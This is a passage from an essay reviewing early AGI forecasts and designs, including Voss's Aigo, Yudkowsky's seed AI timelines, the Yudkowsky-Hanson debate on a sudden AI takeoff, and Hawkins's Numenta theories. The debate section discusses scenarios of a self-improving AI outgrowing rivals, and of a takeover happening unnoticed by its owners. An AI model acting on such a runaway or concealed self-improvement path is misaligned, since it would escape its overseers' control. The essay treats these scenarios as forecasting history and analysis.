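Voss's design was simpler than Novamente in one respect. A single network and a few general abilities were supposed to produce everything else through learning, whereas Goertzel built in a logic and a separate method for evolving programs. In a part of the essay that he wrote with Legg, Voss criticized Novamente for this, arguing that hand-coded reasoning would contain assumptions the system had never learned from experience and would break down in situations its designers had not foreseen.

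However, Voss wrote that intelligence "doesn't comprise one single, brilliant knock-out invention or design feature" and comes from several components working closely together. A short list of requirements can also take a very long program to satisfy. The requirement "adjust its own settings" is short, but Voss counted self-tuning among the neglected research problems. He thought that the foundation is small and most of the mind is learned content, which puts him closer to the simple-path view than Goertzel was, though he did not hold that view himself.

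### Call centers, twice

Voss says his first team spent about five years building its framework and reached what he calls "proto-AGI", a system that could learn and reason to a limited extent. The team then went into business, and in 2008 Voss founded Smart Action to automate telephone calls. The product got its first client in 2009, according to AI Business' *How SmartAction is revolutionising Voice Self Service with IVA* (2015). By 2015 someone else was running the company.

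Selling the product pulled the work away from general intelligence. "There are tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow," Voss said in *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, an undated Emerj interview. Typing human knowledge into the system was always a quicker and cheaper way to get good results, so he used the business to fund a separate research company, AGI Innovations.

Voss left Smart Action in December 2017 and became head of Aigo the same month, according to The Org's *Peter Voss*. Aigo sold "a chatbot with a brain" to businesses with large call centers. Its best-known customer, the 1-800-Flowers group, normally hired 3,000 temporary workers around Valentine's Day, and Voss says Aigo automated about 90% of the group's chat support. This was a commercial success, but people had to enter business rules and other knowledge by hand, since the system could not learn the job by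 reading the manuals.

The 2023 paper shows how far the product had moved from the 2002 plan. Early prototypes had simulated vision, hearing and touch. The 2023 version worked only with language and no longer had built-in support for the numerical patterns that Voss had based his original design on. Voss and Jovanović put restoring that support first on their roadmap to AGI, followed by the ability to form concepts. In 2002 Voss had called forming concepts without human help one of the key tests of intelligence. The roadmap included "High School" and "Graduate" levels but gave no dates.

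Voss did give timelines elsewhere. Emerj's interviewer heard estimates of 18 months and three years for near-human AGI with practical uses, though neither was firm. In *Aigo.ai with Peter Voss* (2023), an episode of the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, Voss said he wanted to hire a hundred people and thought AGI was "only a few years away". Around the end of 2024 he put the commercial business on hold and had his team remove the handcrafted knowledge so that the system could learn in stages, like a young child. FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), a notice for a talk he gave that February, still described Aigo as a proto-AGI. In the Boom Room interview a little later, he said Aigo could reach the level of a college graduate in about 18 months if he could raise more money.

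### Money, investors and the narrow AI trap

Voss thinks AGI is late because nobody has combined the right theory with enough funding. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) add that few researchers work on AGI directly, and that academics and companies have stronger incentives to publish papers and produce impressive demonstrations. Even a well-funded project with a good theory can fall into what they call the "Narrow AI Trap", in which programmers under pressure for quick results solve a problem with their own intelligence instead of building a system that can solve it.

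Some of this fits the company's history. Voss told the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots that much of the company's effort over the previous 15 years had gone into security, reliability and capacity for business customers. When he tried to raise money, investors' experts asked which kind of deep learning he used, and lost interest when he said none. He told Intel's podcast in about 2024 that language models could not become AGI because the model itself does not change as it receives new information. He said he would reconsider if somebody found a way to train a system in bulk and then keep updating it in real time.

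But the commercial trap cannot fully excuse the 2006 estimate. Voss had warned in his 2002 essay that "commercial considerations hijack a project's direction" and recommended a clear development plan as protection, so a realistic forecast from his company should have allowed for the danger. He also made the forecast after several years of building the system and before the call-center business started, when he was in a good position to know how fast the work was going.

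The reliance on hand-entered knowledge is awkward for Voss too. Customers would presumably have preferred a system that could learn their business from a manual, since they would have paid less to set it up. If typing in the rules was cheaper, the learning engine was not yet good enough. Voss answers that narrow systems will win until a general one gets close to human level. That may be true, but it would mean that investors could not judge his design from its early results, just as they could not judge Novamente from a partial system.

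In 2026 Voss said that he could have built AGI twenty years earlier with a lot of money, a condition that his 2006 forecast did not include. If his estimate of three to six years assumed generous funding, he should have said so, because he had no assurance of getting it. If it assumed the money his company could expect, it was wrong, because by his own account nobody had built AGI by 2012, or by 2016, when his outer limit of ten years ran out.

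The newest estimate, 18 months, is explicitly conditional on funding. That period would have ended in late 2027 if the money had arrived at once, and any delay pushes the date back. Boom Room also recorded a test that would not require Voss to reveal his design. An AGI should learn a new job as easily as a person does, for example by reading a call center's manuals, listening to some calls and then taking calls itself. An investor could try a small version today by giving the system an unfamiliar manual and not letting its programmers help.

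## Seed AI: Yudkowsky's estimate and his debate with Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky also thought that a small team could start building artificial general intelligence within a few years, but he expected the AI to finish the work. The team would only have to build a seed AI, a first AI able to improve its own design. In a November 1999 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky wrote that he had invented the term. He explained that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite the code and its architecture. The smarter version would then redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could develop nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom.

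### From a deadline to a forecast

Yudkowsky was 20 when he published *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a book-length account of how to reach the Singularity. He set a target of 2010 for finishing the project and added that 2005 would be better. When he announced the plan on January 1, 2000, he attached a condition: "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

Yudkowsky chose the date to meet a deadline and had not worked out how long the project would take. He feared that people would use nanotechnology in wars that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first. In 1999 he had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. That guess should count as a failed forecast, but the AI target shouldn't, because the plan described it as "not the most likely date".

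Yudkowsky's original plan called for more than a small team. He wrote that a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" on a realistic budget. He wanted volunteers to write the core as open-source software. An industry would then grow around it, at first selling AI that helped programmers find bugs, and its companies would do much of the remaining work.

He soon reversed this. In a note added after he founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he declared much of the plan obsolete, because he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. A private research team would build it in three stages. In January 2001 a reader of the mailing list recalled that his date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that he had, above all, "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network" (a cluster of ordinary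 computers). His range still extended to 2020, but 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date.

He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed from 10¹⁷ operations a second to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and he reasoned that the brain needs huge numbers of them working at once mainly to do jobs that a fast chip could do one step after another. But the reduction applies only to jobs of that kind. If the brain recalls a memory by comparing the present scene with every stored memory at once, a possibility he raised a year later, a serial chip has to make all those comparisons one by one, with no reduction in the computing power needed.

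Another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, asked where she could find the project plans, the staff and the money. Yudkowsky replied that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, but had not claimed to have written it down. The institute still needed tax-exempt status, a design detailed enough for engineers to work from, donors, and the engineers themselves. A date of 2008 left about seven years to do all of this and build the AI.

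The best-known version of the forecast also dates from about 2001. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes Yudkowsky's expectation that his institute's AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess was 2008 to 2015, and that he had arrived at such a range by moving both ends outward until an earlier or later date seemed unlikely. Unlike the 2010 target, this was a prediction, and as quoted it did not depend on funding. The prediction failed when 2020 ended without a smarter-than-human AI.

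### What he took back

Yudkowsky later disowned his writing from this period, telling readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as "written by a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. Elsewhere he called his work of 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". His main regret was about safety, because he had assumed that a superintelligence would discover for itself what was morally right and so had seen little need to work out how to give it good goals.

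Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, objects that Yudkowsky has written about that mistake but has not publicly reckoned with his overconfident predictions about technology. Garfinkel admits that he picked his examples to make a case, and he later said he should have either defended his broader claim, about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, more explicitly or dropped it. But an online exchange from 2008 supports the narrower complaint. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought he could build AGI in a few years. Moshe Looks, who developed MOSES for Novamente, reminded him that in 1996 he had claimed that $100 million a year would give him a reasonable chance of reaching the singularity by 2005. Yudkowsky posted a correction, saying that he did not remember the claim and that he had been thinking of brute force on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

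That explanation fits 1996, but in January 2001 he planned to use a cluster of ordinary computers and a small staff. He may have forgotten how confident he had been.

### Why a seed might be enough

Yudkowsky made the fullest case for seed AI in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing. He listed advantages that an AI would have over people in improving itself. A human programmer has no sense organ for code and must puzzle it out line by line, like a blind person painting. Yudkowsky wanted to give an AI something like a visual system for code, which might let it program better than people while still being fairly stupid in other ways.

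A seed AI could also add new hardware to itself. Yudkowsky cited an estimate that the human prefrontal cortex had grown about sixfold, relative to that of other primates, over five million years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 1.5 × log₂ 6, or about 3.9 years. He granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, so the comparison shows only how quickly hardware could improve.

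Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how much each improvement helps in finding the next. Suppose a first improvement of size 1 lets the AI find another of size r, which leads to one of size r², and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1.

If r is 0.5, self-improvement only doubles the original gain, and if r is 0.9, it multiplies the gain by ten. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the AI keeps improving until something else, such as a shortage of hardware, stops it. Yudkowsky later compared this to a nuclear reactor, which does little until each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly more than one other to split.

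Nobody knew r for an AI that had not been built. The nearest thing to a test was Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat wrote before he started Cyc. Eurisko revised its own rules of thumb, and in 2000 Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI. It found original solutions in game-playing and chip design, although Yudkowsky acknowledged that Lenat's accounts may have been mildly exaggerated. But it needed Lenat's guidance and eventually ran out of useful changes to make, which suggests that its r was below 1.

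Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement would benefit a seed AI only once it had some general intelligence. At first the AI could work only on small parts of itself, and programmers would have to supply clear measures of success. Getting a complete mind to work would be "a heroic feat in itself". He expected self-improvement to speed up progress after this feat, but his forecast also required a small team to accomplish it within a few years.

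### Five levels and no single principle

The 2002 chapter opens by arguing against the simple path. Intelligence, Yudkowsky wrote, is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope of finding one law that explains everything, as physicists sometimes do. He argued that this hope had led researchers to treat each idea as a possible secret of intelligence and discard it when it fell short. Even Lenat apparently did not reuse Eurisko's methods in Cyc.

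Yudkowsky compared the parts of a mind to organs. A heart does not help an animal with any one task, such as hunting, but without it the animal cannot do anything. In the same way, he expected general intelligence to need many specialized parts that depend on one another. He arranged them in five levels, each built from the one below:

- **Code:** what programmers write, corresponding to neurons in the brain.
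- **Sensory modalities:** systems such as vision, which programmers can largely build in.
- **Concepts:** reusable patterns that the system learns from experience.
- **Thoughts:** temporary combinations of concepts, like sentences.
- **Deliberation:** sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design.

He illustrated the levels by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. Most people can do this in about a second. They take only the shape from "triangular", turn the flat figure into a solid one, and perhaps round off the edges because sharp glass is dangerous. A program that stores "triangular" and "light bulb" as two labels cannot do any of this, because it has no mental image to change.

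Yudkowsky thought that leaving out the lower levels was the most damaging mistake in AI. Suppose researchers did not know how a computer adds and tried to type in every sum as a separate fact. For two 32-bit numbers, they would need a table of 2³² × 2³² entries, or about 18 billion billion. A chip adds them with a small circuit that works bit by bit. Yudkowsky suspected that much of the common-sense knowledge people were typing into databases resembled this table. For example, someone who can picture a journey does not need a stored rule that going from A to B and then from B to C leads from A to C. He conceded that the comparison was somewhat unfair and did not prove his diagnosis.

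Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an elaborate learning system that would then acquire its own concepts, so this design did not require them to supply all the knowledge themselves. He pointed out that nobody is born knowing about butterflies, and that a butterfly concept typed in by hand would be poorer than one learned by looking.

The chapter contains a theory and no experiments, and it leaves the central algorithms unspecified. Yudkowsky wrote that a concept must apply to what the system senses, combine with other concepts, and be learnable from experience with a practical amount of computing. He thought these difficulties would multiply. If meeting each requirement separately took ten attempts, meeting all three at once could take a thousand attempts rather than thirty. He also advised researchers to assume that AI is always harder than it looks, "even after you take this rule into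 account". That is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 2008, made only a year or so earlier.

Yudkowsky still hoped for a small team. By 2005, according to Garfinkel, he was relying on a deeper theory that he had not published. He wrote that it might let the institute manage with fewer people, though they would "have to be brilliant". The institute had meanwhile announced Flare, a programming language for building the seed AI, but Yudkowsky dropped Flare years before 2008.

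### A test for AI designs

By 2008 Yudkowsky had become a severe critic of people who thought they knew how to build a mind. In *Dreams of AI Design*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that having a mind teaches a person little about how minds work, because people can't observe nearly all of what their minds do. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood and that this made people calm and contemplative. An AI designer who accepted this might try to make a computer wiser by cooling it. The designer would still not have explained what "contemplative" meant, and would be relying on his own brain to imagine it.

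Chess shows what a real explanation looks like. To say that a program should make good moves is useless until someone works out a procedure, such as checking each move, each reply to it and so on, then choosing the move with the best outcome against strong play. Yudkowsky's other example was evidence. People can say endlessly that evidence supports a belief, but Bayes's theorem gives a number:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

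Suppose burglars break into a house on one night in a thousand, and an alarm rings on 95% of those nights and 1% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a burglary when the alarm rings is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9%. A machine can calculate this without feeling convinced. Yudkowsky called the theorem only a first step, because it does not account for where hypotheses come from.

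He advised investors to ask what an AI does and why it should work, without letting the designer point to humans as an example. A designer's confidence is poor evidence that a design works, because his feeling of understanding may come from his own brain supplying the meaning of the labels. In the discussion that followed, Goertzel said his forecast of three to ten years might be mistaken but was not naive.

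Much of Yudkowsky's own 2002 theory would fail this test. He had warned that the light bulb exercise was not evidence, but he had no procedure as definite as a chess search for learning a concept. His new estimate reflected this. In the same discussion, he was asked what he would do if the US government put him in charge of a huge AGI project. He said he would want about $5 million a year for ten researchers and ten students, and perhaps as much again for outside work. With luck, they would be "ready to start coding in less than a decade". In 2001 he had expected to finish in about that time. He still thought there was a real chance that someone else would build AGI within five years, probably without making it safe.

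Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, found a gap in the test, because a precise software copy of a particular person's brain might work even if nobody understood intelligence. He wrote that if airplanes had been hard enough to design, people might have flown first by imitating birds. He thought copying a brain should be possible within about half a century.

The developers who later built language models similarly know how the training works but cannot explain most of what happens inside the trained network. An investor who insisted on a full explanation would have turned them down. The test can identify a designer who does not understand his own design without showing that the design will fail.

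### One project or a whole economy?

Hanson, who had worked in AI research before he became an economist, wrote for the same blog as Yudkowsky. In late 2008 the two debated there whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's institute later published their posts as a book, together with a live debate from 2011.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which would use its own tools to make better tools until it overtook whole industries. He then discussed a similar idea from Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who thought that a team using computers to improve its own methods would keep getting better at improving them. Engelbart's laboratory produced important inventions, but others adopted them and his team did not pull ahead of everyone else. Hanson saw this as the normal pattern. Every firm relies on thousands of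 tools and ideas from elsewhere, so even a big improvement in a few of them makes a modest difference to the whole.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not improved anyone's brain, whereas a self-improving AI would improve its own ability to improve itself. He pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains resemble human ones but who contribute nothing to science. To him this suggested that a modest change in architecture could produce an enormous change in ability. Hanson instead argued that humans crossed a threshold once, when they became able to accumulate knowledge and pass it on. Machines can already inherit human knowledge, so in his view a better architecture need not bring a second leap of that size.

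Yudkowsky also argued that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte. The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters of four kinds, which makes 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and describing them at even one bit each would take some 15,000 times as much information as the genome contains. The genes therefore cannot list every connection, which is good evidence that a brain grows from a much shorter set of instructions. It is weaker evidence that a few people could write those instructions, since 0.8 gigabytes of text would fill more than a thousand books.

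He added that the brain "just doesn't look all that complicated" compared with human inventions such as computer operating systems. This need not contradict his 2002 attack on simple principles, since operating systems are also complicated. But large organizations write modern operating systems, so the comparison is weak evidence that a small team could build AI.

Yudkowsky admired Lenat's program Eurisko for working on itself, while Hanson admired Lenat's decision to leave it for Cyc. Hanson took this decision as a sign that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He expected progress to come from a vast stock of knowledge and many modest innovations, which firms would share or sell to one another.

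| | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | One small group could be enough | Many specialized firms and laboratories |
| Main source of progress | A few deep insights into architecture | Accumulated content and many small improvements |
| Pace | Little visible effect, then a leap within weeks or even days | Possibly very fast growth, but spread across the economy |
| Leads between rivals | One project can leave all the others behind | Rivals stay close by copying, buying and trading |

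Hanson thought machine minds might make the economy grow many times faster, as farming and then industry had each done, so that it doubled in about a month instead of about 15 years. But he doubted that one project would capture most of that growth.

Yudkowsky's scenario was more extreme. In the 2011 debate he described a team much like the AGI projects of the day that finds some new insights, goes into its basement and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Garfinkel reports that when Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested that economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once the AI had nanotechnology. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay on such scenarios, also mentions the small team, the short time and "very little compute".

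A head start matters far more when progress is fast. Suppose one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If ability on some scale doubles every year, the leader is about 19% better. If it doubles every week, the leader is 2¹³, or about 8,000, times better. Even at that rate, the leader is never more than twice as good if the rival can copy each advance within a week. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore needed both rapid self-improvement and slow copying, so Hanson could accept rapid self-improvement and still expect many competitors.

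### How they read the evidence later

In October 2017 Google's laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that was given the rules of the board game Go and learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Yudkowsky soon claimed this as evidence for his side, because the program had become stronger than its predecessor without using centuries of human knowledge about Go, and its design was simpler. Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists, and that general intelligence would probably need many more such tools.

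Hanson had a point about how far the result could generalize. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much practice material as its computing power allows. Most human activities offer nothing comparable. But the result counted against the idea that an AI must always start from a large store of human knowledge.

Both men could later cite language models as evidence. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that OpenAI's GPT-3, released the year before, worked across more subjects than he had told Hanson even complex designs would, and did so with a simpler architecture. He concluded that events had gone further in his direction than he himself had predicted. This is fair on generality, since one network learned to translate, write programs and answer questions, while Hanson had expected more reliance on separate parts from specialized suppliers. But GPT-3's simplicity also means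 that Yudkowsky had overestimated how complex the architecture needed to be, and the 2002 chapter had depended on that complexity.

Garfinkel judged in 2022 that progress over the previous decade had looked closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's, although Hanson had not foreseen modern neural networks either. Enormous amounts of computing and data had been central to that progress. By contrast, Yudkowsky had said in the 2008 discussion that he did not think AGI was limited by hardware "at all", and that just making proper use of a billion operations a second would be a tremendous challenge.

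Hanson was right that accumulated content would matter, though its form fit neither man's theory. Language models learn from text that people had already written for other purposes. Developers didn't have to enter it as logical statements, as Cyc's staff did, and at first they could collect much of it without buying it from specialized firms. Hanson's expectation about rivals has been more accurate. Several companies have built models of similar ability, often within months of one another, and they employ far more people than the basement team in Yudkowsky's scenario.

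In March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson still thought a sudden takeover unlikely, because one system would have to find a far better way to improve itself than everyone else had, keep improving across a wide range of tasks, and do so without its owners noticing. That same month, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments tracking the sale of specialized chips. This proposal makes sense only if dangerous AI needs a great deal of hardware, at least for now, which is a large change from the earlier scenario of an AI in a basement. He remained convinced that superhuman AI would be disastrous, and in 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published a book arguing that it would kill everyone.

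Part of the 2008 dispute remains undecided. Yudkowsky was wrong about the team and the computers that would produce the first widely capable AI. But his claim about runaway self-improvement concerns a later stage, when AI does most AI research, and companies are only beginning to approach that stage. Garfinkel wrote in 2022 that the prediction of a sudden leap seemed very likely to fail. He may still be right, but gradual progress while people did most of the research is weak evidence about how fast AI will improve once machines do it.

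## Numenta: one algorithm for the whole cortex

Yudkowsky blamed AI's failures on the hope that a single law would explain intelligence. Jeff Hawkins thought he had found something close to such a law in the brain. In *On Intelligence*, Hawkins and Blakeslee (2004) argued that every part of the neocortex, the wrinkled outer layer of the human brain, runs the same learning procedure, which predicts what will happen next. If so, anyone who worked out the procedure could build it in silicon and let the machine learn the rest. This was the best-known simple path of the period, and Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 to follow it.

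Hawkins had wanted to work on brain theory since 1979. Intel, where he worked, turned down his proposal for a one-person group on the subject. MIT, whose AI researchers saw no need to study brains, rejected his application in 1981. He then made his money in handheld computers and opened his own brain research institute in 2002, so he depended less on investors than Goertzel did. He admits that he expected a simple answer long before he had one, and writes that he has "never liked complexity, in either science or technology", but he based his case on anatomy rather than that preference.

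### Mountcastle's proposal

In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the cortex looks much the same everywhere. The areas for hearing, touch, movement and language have the same layers, cell types and connections. He proposed that they also perform the same operation. On this account, an area handles vision because its input comes from the eyes, and genes specify which areas connect to each other.

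Experiments on animals support him. Surgeons rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the area that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets came to see with it. Other researchers moved pieces of visual cortex in newborn rats to an area for touch, where the transplanted tissue processed touch. Human adults blind from birth use the visual area when they read braille. People who can read also have an area that specializes in letters and digits, although writing is far too recent for evolution to have prepared one.

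Hawkins and Blakeslee acknowledge that the cortex is not completely uniform. Areas differ in thickness, mix of cell types, reach of horizontal connections, and density of cells and synapses (the connections between neurons). The main visual area has extra divisions in one of its layers. Neuroscientists also dispute the size, function and importance of the cortical column, the vertical group of cells that Mountcastle took to be the basic unit.

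Mountcastle attributed the differences between cortical areas to their connections. He may be right, but the proposal is hard to refute because a defender can explain almost any difference this way. The rewiring experiments are better evidence, since they show that one patch of cortex can take over another's function. But they mostly swap one sense for another, and all the senses deliver streams of signals with similar regularities, so the experiments are weaker evidence that planning works the same way as seeing.

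### Predicting the next note

Mountcastle had not specified the common operation. Hawkins proposed that the cortex is a memory. A neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to fire and reset, and a person can tell within half a second whether a photograph contains a cat. A signal can therefore pass through at most 0.5 / 0.005 = 100 neurons in a row. Hawkins thought that no computer could do anything useful in 100 steps, however many processors it had, and concluded that the brain must be looking up answers it has already stored.

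This argument now looks weak. Neural networks recognize cats by passing a picture through a few dozen layers, each with thousands of units working at once, which shows that a short chain of steps can do a great deal of computing if each step does enough in parallel.

The rest of the theory does not depend on that argument. Hawkins proposed that the cortex stores sequences, and stores them as relationships. Someone who knows "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" recognizes it in any key, even when all the notes are different, so the memory must hold the intervals between notes. Counted in half steps, the tune begins 0, +7, 0, +2, 0. To predict an actual note, the brain has to combine an interval with the note it has just heard:

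next note = last note + next interval

Suppose a pianist starts the tune on D and has just played the second D. In Hawkins's theory, the cortex predicts the third note like this:

1. A higher region, which has recognized the tune, signals that a rise of seven half steps comes next. This partly activates every column that represents such a rise, including C–G, D–A and E–B.
2. The D from the ears partly activates every column for an interval that starts on D, including D–E, D–A and D–B.
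3. Only D–A receives both signals, so the region predicts an A.
4. If the A arrives, the region keeps sending upward a constant signal, which works as a name for the tune. If the pianist hits a B, the region passes the surprise upward, and it keeps rising until some region can account for it.

Hawkins expected the same process at every level. Notes make up phrases and phrases make up songs, much as edges make up noses and noses make up faces. Lower regions follow details that change quickly, while higher ones hold patterns that change slowly. Behavior uses the same process in reverse, as when the stored pattern for a speech unfolds into phrases, then words, then commands to the muscles.

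A column learns by strengthening the connections that are active when it fires. Eventually these connections can make the column fire before its input arrives, which Hawkins calls a prediction.

Hawkins had good reasons to think that a common algorithm existed, but the theory was not complete enough to program. A region has to sort its inputs into kinds before it can store a sequence, since no two sights or sounds are exactly alike. Hawkins and Blakeslee write that this sorting is complicated and poorly understood, and they assume that the region has already done it. They also offer only their preferred guess about how a region produces its constant name for a sequence, though these two steps are the hard parts of recognizing anything.

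To his credit, he listed predictions that neuroscientists could test, including that some cells should fire in anticipation of an event. A laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor had already told him of cells in rats that fired when the rat expected a sound, even if no sound came. This is decent evidence that the cortex predicts, but it does not show that prediction is the cortex's main function or is enough for intelligence.

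### The dates Hawkins gave

Hawkins was more cautious about dates than Goertzel or Voss. In *On Intelligence* he wrote that if enough people worked on the problem, useful prototypes and simulations of the cortex might be possible "within just a few years". He hoped intelligent machines would be one of the hottest areas of technology within ten years and expected entrepreneurs to start the industry's future giants in that time, but he declined to be more specific.

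Hawkins had asked audiences at neuroscience conferences how long they would have to wait for a working theory of the cortex. About 5% said five to ten years. Roughly half of the others said ten to fifty years, and most of the remainder said longer. Hawkins agreed with the more optimistic answers.

None of this is a forecast of AGI in Goertzel's sense. Hawkins measured a machine's intelligence by how well its memory predicts, whether or not it behaves like a person. He wanted to leave out the older parts of the brain, which supply emotions and drives. He thought a machine would need a humanlike life to converse like a human on every subject. The machines he had in mind would understand traffic, weather or proteins.

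Machine learning was booming by 2014, more or less as he had hoped, but because of neural networks, which he had said rested on the wrong scientific framework. Such networks went on to do several of the jobs he had in mind for cortical machines, including recognizing speech and predicting the shapes of proteins. Like the cortex in his theory, today's language models learn by predicting what comes next and repeat one kind of unit throughout, although their designers did not copy that unit from the cortex.

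### How much design fits in a genome?

Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2029, argued in a 2005 book, before Yudkowsky did, that the brain's design must fit in the genome and so could not be too complicated. Both started from a raw size of about 800 million bytes, but Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce this to about 50 million, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010). In an earlier essay, Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he pointed out that some sequences occur hundreds of thousands of times. If a sequence of 300 letters occurs 300,000 times, writing out every copy takes 22.5 million bytes, while storing it once with a list of its positions, at 4 bytes each, takes about 1.2 million.

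Kurzweil's figure for the compressed genome ranged over the years from 12 million to 100 million bytes. Copies of a repeated sequence differ slightly because of mutations, and lossless compression has to record every difference, so 50 million is probably too low. Still, many of those mutations presumably do nothing, and even the full 800 million bytes is far too little to list every connection in the brain.

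The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked Kurzweil's reasoning in August 2010. Part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) noted that both men thought nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone, and that Kurzweil denied having claimed otherwise. He wanted to study the brain itself and used the genome only to estimate how complicated the brain's design could be.

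A more serious objection is that a genome does nothing by itself. Cells have to read it, the chemistry of the embryo affects which genes are active where, and a body and years of experience shape the brain that results. Let G be the genome, C the cellular machinery that reads it, and E everything that happens to the growing person. By the same reasoning that applied to a learning program and its data,

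K(adult brain) ≤ |G| + |C| + |E| + c

Kurzweil counted only |G|. His defenders reply that the other terms contain no design for thinking. The machinery that reads human genes is much like a mouse's and builds livers as well as brains, so it is hard to see where it would store anything specific to human intelligence. The body does not seem to hold the design either, since people can lose a sense or a limb and still think.

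The reply is less convincing when applied to experience. Children learn language, counting and ways of arguing from other people, and these are partly methods of thinking that took many generations to develop. But a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not master them, so genes must supply much of the ability to learn them. On balance, Kurzweil's argument still gives a rough limit on how much programmers would have to write, provided the machine can then learn from a culture as rich as ours.

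Fifty million bytes could describe hundreds of different mechanisms, so Minsky could accept the figure as easily as Hawkins could. Kurzweil himself warned in the Edge essay against reducing the brain to a few simple principles.

Fifty million bytes is also a lot of code for a small team. At 50 characters a line, it comes to a million lines, which would take a dozen programmers more than eight years at 10,000 lines each per year, even if they knew from the start what to write. And the size of a design is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to produce this one.

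In a 2008 blog post, *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a computer scientist who had just hosted a talk by Goertzel wrote that he suspected the genes store something like a short recursive rule that generates the brain. He thought designs based on a single theory would eventually prove more robust than designs like Goertzel's, though he did not think such designs were possible yet, because nobody understood how the brain was organized. He wrote that Hawkins's book made plenty of sense but had not produced strong AI.

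### From sequences to maps

Numenta called its version of the theory hierarchical temporal memory. *Jeff Hawkins' Theory of the Neocortex* pairs it with the cortical learning algorithm, a more detailed account of how a region learns. The company used its software in a useful but narrow AI product that spotted anomalies in streams of data, such as readings from computer servers. In 2015 Numenta published a benchmark for this task, on which its own detector came first.

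Meanwhile, Hawkins changed the theory. In a talk at MIT, *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, he proposed that perception depends on location. He developed this idea into the Thousand Brains Theory, the subject of his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. In the 2004 theory, each region of the hierarchy stored part of an object, such as a face or a cup, but in the new theory a single column can learn the entire object.

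A column models an object with a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object. As a fingertip moves over a mug, the column records what the finger feels at each location and builds a three-dimensional map. Thousands of columns build their own maps and compare guesses, which Hawkins calls voting, so the cortex needs fewer levels of hierarchy than he had once thought.

This revision kept Mountcastle's proposal but changed the supposed common operation from storing sequences to storing maps. The size of the change suggests that in 2005 Hawkins did not yet have the algorithm he founded Numenta to build, so his hope for useful prototypes within a few years was premature.

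### Monty's test results

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, published the first measurements of Monty, a program that implements the new theory and takes its name from Mountcastle. Monty sees only a small patch of an object at a time, including its color, its distance and the way its surface curves. It keeps a long list of guesses, each of which specifies an object, the object's rotation, the sensor's location on it and a score for the evidence so far. Whenever the sensor moves, Monty updates every plausible guess:

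new location = old location + movement (rotated to fit the guess)

Monty then compares what it senses with what it has stored near that location. A match raises the guess's score, and a mismatch in shape lowers it. If the two leading guesses are a mug and a soup can, Monty finds where their maps differ most, at the mug's handle, and moves the sensor there.

The researchers tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator, after it had seen each one from 14 angles.

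| Test condition | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Angles it had learned | 98.6% |
| New random angles | 93.0% |
| New angles, with noise in the sensors | 88.1% |
| New angles and noise, with every object turned blue | 73.1% |

Monty also learned quickly. After a single view of each object, it identified about 50% of them. A vision transformer, a common kind of neural network for images, identified about 30% when trained from scratch on the same views, and random guessing would get 1.3%. When learning the objects one at a time, Monty forgot little, whereas a vision transformer overwrote what it had learned earlier. Voss found this kind of continuous learning missing from language models.

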